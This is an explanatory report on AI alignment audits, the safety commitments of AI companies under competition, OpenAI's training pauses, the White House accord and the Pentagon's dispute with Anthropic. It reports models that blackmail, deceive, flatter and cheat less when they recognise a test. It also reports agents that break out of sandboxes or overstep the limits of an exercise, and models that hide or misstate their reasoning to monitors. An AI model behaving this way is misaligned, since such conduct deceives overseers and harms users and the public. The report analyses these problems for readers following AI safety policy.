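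It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to competition. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, attributes much of the same trend to simple additions to the training data. After one set of additions, Claude models almost entirely stopped taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in the tests that had first revealed this behaviour. Such simple fixes support Rinehart's case, because a company can make them without falling far behind its rivals. But xAI faces the same competition, and its Grok 4 deceived users at an elevated rate. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". Competition evidently does not improve every company's models, and the audits include no developers without competitors for comparison.

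### Whether a good score means a good goal

An audit measures how often a model misbehaves in situations the auditor creates, which is only indirect evidence of the model's goals. A better score can mean that training changed what the model generally tries to do, that training removed the misbehaviour only in situations like the tested ones, or that the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

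Some evidence suggests that the progress was real. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and that the resulting model was less aware of them and better behaved. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models mentioned being tested about half as often, but most models misbehaved at broadly similar rates. This suggests that awareness of testing had only a modest effect on the 2025 scores, although Anthropic could count awareness only when a model put it into words.

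Narrow improvement, in which a model gets better only on the behaviours tested, is harder to rule out. In 2026 Anthropic explored new simulated workplaces and again found concerning behaviour, despite substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. Leike calls the audits a metric that developers can "hill-climb on", meaning that they can improve a model step by step against its score. This is useful to engineers, but it also makes the score a target, much as thumbs-up ratings were for GPT-4o. A developer that trains against a score needs another way to find the faults that the score doesn't measure.

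There may be no single hidden goal for the audits to find. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that today's models pursue something like the appearance of success, driven by various habits that did well in training rather than by a coherent plan against their developers. GPT-4o's flattery looks like one of those habits, but users had as much reason to worry about bad advice as if it had come from such a plan.

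### The scores in late 2026

The evidence since Leike expressed his optimism in January 2026 has been more mixed. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a test of hacking skills in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had given the model internet access and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

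Models have also become better at recognising tests. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's newest public model a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, released two months earlier, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work. The newer model also cheated less without the line, so its behaviour may have improved while its test scores became less reliable.

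Anthropic looks for this problem in models' internal activity as well as in what they write. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, it found that awareness of being tested had affected a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the good behaviour seen in audits would continue in ordinary use.

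## AI companies' safety promises under competition

An audit restrains a developer only if the developer will act on a bad result. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out when they would hold a model back. (The "frontier" is the most capable models at any given time.) The frameworks began as voluntary promises, though laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Each company still writes its own framework, chooses its own tests and can change the terms.

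### How a framework works

A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. The company names an ability that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a *capability threshold*, the level at which it considers the danger serious. It then tests new models, and if one reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, for the worst dangers, before training it further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these documents share.

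OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and the more dangerous "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

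Most thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than its goals, but one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) addresses divergent goals more directly. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a system should make a strong argument that it won't carry out such sabotage. At first, that argument may rest largely on the system not being capable enough.

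### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to "adjust" its safety requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, determine that looser safeguards would not meaningfully add to it, and announce the adjustment. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

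The argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards is that they cannot remove the danger from a rival's unprotected system. This is fairly persuasive for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help. It is much less persuasive for divergent goals, because each system can go wrong on its own, so a second unsafe system adds to the risk from the first. Read strictly, OpenAI's conditions would therefore seldom allow it to relax safeguards against divergent goals. But OpenAI interprets the conditions itself, and critics had already accused it of lowering its standards.

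Anthropic's original promise, made in its 2023 policy, was stricter. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it was committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

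Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

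The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and ask why any other company should promise what Anthropic won't. A promise to stop is most useful when a company has much to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching that point. Leaving the promise in place without intending to honour it would have been worse, however, because governments and employees might have relied on it.

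#### The promises to delay that remain

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. Two of its three commitments about competitors concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
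| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The list does not cover a close race in which one serious competitor lacks strong safeguards. Narrow leads are the dangerous ones in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so Anthropic has promised to be careful in the easier case. The evidence Anthropic requires is also hard to get, since one secretive competitor could prevent it from showing either that it is well ahead or that everyone else is safe.

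Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes the argument that "someone else will do it anyway" harder to use quietly. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, must approve the risk assessment, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. *Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

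### OpenAI stops alone

OpenAI announced a unilateral pause six months after Anthropic warned that such a pause could make the world less safe. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber risk.

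OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its automated monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. This ongoing overhead is part of the alignment tax in the broad sense.

The delay to Astra was short. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so heavy the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. By then, Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause that rival companies would join.

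OpenAI halted work again on 20 September, this time on both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. Work resumed on 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

During that pause OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers want from an agent, but it also keeps an agent looking for ways around barriers.

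| When | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Some work resumed within weeks, while much remained on hold on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
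| Announced 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold at the time of the announcement |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model's limited internet access | 11 days |
| Announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | By mid-November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

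Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were already taking smaller steps, such as giving new models to selected partners first.

### Rules that outlast a pause

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries is hard. Each new generation of models can bring abilities that nobody planned,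 whereas engineers know fairly well how a reactor behaves.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must stop work unless they can argue that it is safe. A weak test makes that argument harder, whereas under a simple threshold it makes going ahead easier, because work continues unless a test shows danger. The benefit depends on whether the people judging the argument are willing to reject it.

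By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review at each step from research through employee use to public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the system that controls this fails, OpenAI's frontier research models also stop producing output. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

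These measures are more substantial than a two-week pause because they apply to every later model. They have not kept models with dangerous abilities off the market, and OpenAI never promised that they would. By November it had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity. The possibility of that rating had slowed Astra in August, but three months later the rating was normal for the company's newest models. Releasing models with this rating is consistent with the framework if the safeguards are good enough, a judgement OpenAI makes itself.

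### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

Anthropic has replaced its old promise to pause with a *risk report*, published every three to six months, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The August 2026 report disclosed several lapses. The ones listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* include a production training run that directly trained on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

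Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

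Anthropic's policy explicitly allows a safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities, but that argument weakens as models become more capable. If METR is right, Anthropic will need much better evidence about its models' goals when competition leaves the least time to collect it.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Yet the policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company and lets reviewers publish their criticisms.

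### Resignations and dismissals

Employees can restrain a company because they see its test results first and can object, leave or warn the public. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

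On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

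Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company can have good reason to protect information about a model with dangerous hacking skills, but it can also use confidentiality to avoid embarrassment. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for talking to employees and resolving disputes. The pilot makes it less likely that OpenAI simply wanted to keep METR out, but it does not show that employees feel free to raise concerns outside those procedures.

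The resignations are also hard to interpret, because the people most worried about a company's conduct are the most likely to leave. Robinson's job, however, gave him an unusually good view of the gap between OpenAI's tests and its public reports. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio called for more resignations in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations can alert the public, but if many people followed his advice, fewer employees would be left to object when a company was deciding whether to release a model.

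### The White House Accord

Before September, the US government had only asked for early access to the most capable models. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary 30-day review but gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, but the accord set no dates.

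The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, naming xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in its place:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
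| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls, and *try* to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping its promises |

A company could meet all the December deadlines without changing any of its models. It has to hire an auditor by the end of the month, but the audit itself has no deadline. The timetable also lets each company decide how fast to train models and when to release them, which is the gap in the accord that Gan identified through modeling.

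The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a deadline therefore faces embarrassment and possibly the administration's anger, but no legal penalty for breaking the accord. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force then told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

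Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This fairly describes its legal force, but shared dates can still help. A company may worry that being the only one to hire an auditor would give its rivals an advantage, and that worry is smaller when six companies do it in the same month. However, the accord covers only those six, and no Chinese developer has signed it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

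### Models that stay inside the company

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some employees want to keep such models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

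Employees with direct knowledge of the problem told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The employees are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, but neither company denied the problem in its reply.

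Holding back a model relieves some of the pressure. Criminals cannot use it without stealing it, and customers do not come to depend on it the way they did on GPT-4o. Its operator can also switch it off without asking anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. In July the company let a limited number of staff use a model built for long tasks, and found kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. This correction was possible because the model had few users.

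But a company can use an unreleased model to gain on its rivals by having it write code, do research and help train its successor. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which the strongest models stay inside the company while customers buy products based on their work, so the company could hold back a model and still earn income from it. Competition would then push the company to use the model more freely internally, where customers and regulators see much less.

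Divergent goals could be especially harmful in systems used inside AI companies. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to arise first in systems that are widely used there, because they could manipulate how their successors are trained or alter the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and several of 2026's most serious incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, involved models that no customer could buy.

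Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to restrain one another. If companies never release their best models, the delay that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model could become much longer.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring its risk reports to cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI says it monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot assessment of agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All three measures depend on the companies' cooperation.

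### Who could have made them stop

Astra is the clearest case of a framework working as intended, because OpenAI slowed down before releasing the model when preliminary evidence suggested it had a dangerous ability. The other stops came after a model had done something it shouldn't. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says the problem behind the July break-in began two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their training environment. An earlier stop might have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI would have had to act on a warning sign before anyone outside the company was hurt.

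The two general pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI says the second hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the evidence of how much comes almost entirely from OpenAI. After the first pause, OpenAI still had more demand for Astra than it could serve. This is some evidence that a company can stop alone for a couple of weeks and stay competitive. It is weak evidence about a six-month pause, which is closer to what Anthropic feared.

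OpenAI presents the pauses as its own decisions, and its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to halt a release, but says the committee "supposedly" has this power. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve some decisions, and the board can change the policy.

California has more power than anyone else outside the AI companies to compel them to act on safety. Its law SB 53, as passed in 2025, allows a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. That is a small sum for these companies, and they can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could matter more. EconoTimes reports that it concerns at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and that the state wants a court to order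 safeguards. OpenAI would have to follow such an order even if its rivals didn't slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want rules that bind everyone. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should decide which safety arguments are good enough. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. It has not yet said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

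## Military demand for AI: the Pentagon's dealings with xAI and Anthropic

A private customer who dislikes a supplier's safety limits can buy from someone else, but a government can also threaten the supplier, and it may want the product for spying or killing. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a contract with xAI a week after the company's chatbot had praised Hitler. In early 2026 the department declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model.

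### Grok and the contracts of July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated its chatbot Grok on 7 July 2025. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler in some of its replies on Musk's social network, X, and denounced "anti-white hate", according to eNCA's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors*. xAI apologised. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant", according to the BBC's *Musk's Grok signs $200m deal with Pentagon days after antisemitism row*. If he was right, the fault resembled GPT-4o's flattery, because the model went along with users when it should have refused.

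On 14 July the Pentagon announced contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to NBC News, it guaranteed each company only $2 million, and the rest depended on how the work went. The Pentagon wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for a variety of missions. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI's products also became available to every federal agency.

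Planning for the contracts began under the Biden administration and did not include xAI. Glenn Parham, a technical lead who helped negotiate the department's AI deals until he left in March 2025, told NBC News that nobody there had held discussions with the company before then. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he said. Musk had spent part of that year working inside the government, cutting federal contracts. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time, and who would be accountable for failures caused by Grok (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Her questions are reasonable, but they are not evidence that Musk influenced the award.

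The contract is easier to defend than its timing. The department had promised little money, had three other suppliers, and could test Grok before relying on it. Offensive posts on a social network are also weak evidence of how well a model summarises intelligence reports. But they were recent evidence that a single update could make xAI lose control of its model's behaviour, which is a serious weakness in a supplier of agents.

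A year later, officials praised Grok's speed to reporters. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, said soldiers using Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The two limits Anthropic kept

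Unlike xAI, Anthropic had a long record with the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this record, mostly from undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

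In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He argued that the law and the elected government should decide what the military does, and that no supplier should hold a veto. When he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them.

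Amodei argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet operate them reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This last concern is about divergent goals, since an official could order a lawful search and get an unlawful one.

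### What the government did

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

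Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the department designated the company under two laws. No company had publicly received that designation under the older law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

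Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company told the court that these measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. A supplier that wants to keep a safety limit must now consider that it could lose other customers as well as the contract.

In June Trump signed a memorandum that addresses the dispute more generally. Departments must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that soldiers depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The rule makes sense as protection against a supplier that switches off a system during a battle, but it could also delay fixes to faulty models. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days because it ran the model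 and needed nobody's permission. A supplier that found a dangerous fault in a military model would first have to persuade an official to give up the capability.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Anthropic's refusal gave its competitors an opening, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his description is hardly neutral. Hegseth's January order had made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory, which left rivals little room to insist on their own limits.

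Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September and expected to finish that month. The replacements included ChatGPT and Grok. From the department's side, this is close to Carlsmith's auction, in which the least cautious bidder wins. Anthropic's restraint drew attention to the issue and may have delayed the department, but it did not prevent the department from getting a model for the uses Anthropic had ruled out.

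A group of employees from Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers' willingness to sell therefore did not mean that everyone who built the models agreed with the terms.

### Two courts and two answers

Because the department had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, after signing off on the claim that Anthropic was a threat, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos,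 in sensitive work. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but objected to the penalties it had added.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. It also said that a company's good intentions make no difference under the law.

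| | Older procurement law | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function, even with good motives |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |
| Position in late November 2026 | The ruling against the designation stands | The designation stands, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

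Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be labelled a threat. In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic similarly objected that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

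### Who the operator is

The department is the operator in the ordinary sense, because it decides to use Claude and answers for the results. From the department's point of view, a model that follows Anthropic's preferences instead of the department's has divergent goals, however admirable those preferences are. The government told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

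Anthropic describes its limits as advice from the people who know the product best. A manufacturer that forbids customers to fly a drone in a storm is warning them that the drone might not do what the pilot wants, rather than taking control of it. On this account, the limits protect the operator's real aims from an unreliable system.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a supplier can limit a model through contract clauses or through training. A contract clause restricts the customer without changing the model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its clauses and could not see the military's prompts. Training changes what the model will do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. In that case a supplier's safety choices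 made a model diverge from its operator's legitimate aims, but the 2026 dispute was about contract clauses.

The department's stronger worry was about future models. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". These findings are compatible because Lin's concerns models already deployed and the court's concerns new versions. The military tests every new version before using it, but testing can miss problems, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery.

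Every supplier's models are unpredictable, however. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability justifies excluding Claude, it counts at least as strongly against replacing it with Grok, which had behaved in ways its own maker disowned.

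The department has a better claim than Anthropic to decide which lawful operations to carry out, because voters and courts can hold it to account for those decisions. It has no such advantage in judging whether a model is reliable enough. An "all lawful uses" term leaves both decisions to the department, so its officials' incentives matter when they judge reliability.

### What an official gains and risks

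An official can point to a new AI system within months of introducing it, but the benefit of waiting is usually invisible. Michael said relying on one supplier had been a mistake because its model might not have "kept up with the frontier", leaving soldiers worse equipped. Buying from several suppliers is sensible, and it also protects officials from blame for falling behind. Pressure also comes from below. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Another refused to look at work until staff had run it through AI at least once.

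Secrecy can make an official more willing to deploy an unreliable system. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing, and the official gains 1 point of reputation if it works and loses 10 if it fails publicly. If every failure becomes public, deploying changes the official's reputation by an expected 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the official waits. If half of all failures stay secret and don't affect the official's reputation, the expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.4, so the official deploys. Blame for delay can have the same effect without secrecy. If the official would lose 0.5 points by waiting, deploying at −0.1 is the better choice.

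Screenshots that users posted online helped correct ChatGPT's problems, but soldiers can't post classified conversations. Military secrecy is often necessary, but it removes this means of correction. The version of Claude made for national security customers recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them. The people most at risk if a military AI system fails include civilians near a target, Americans whose data the system collects, and soldiers who rely on its advice. They may have no say in the decision to deploy it and no way to learn what caused the harm.

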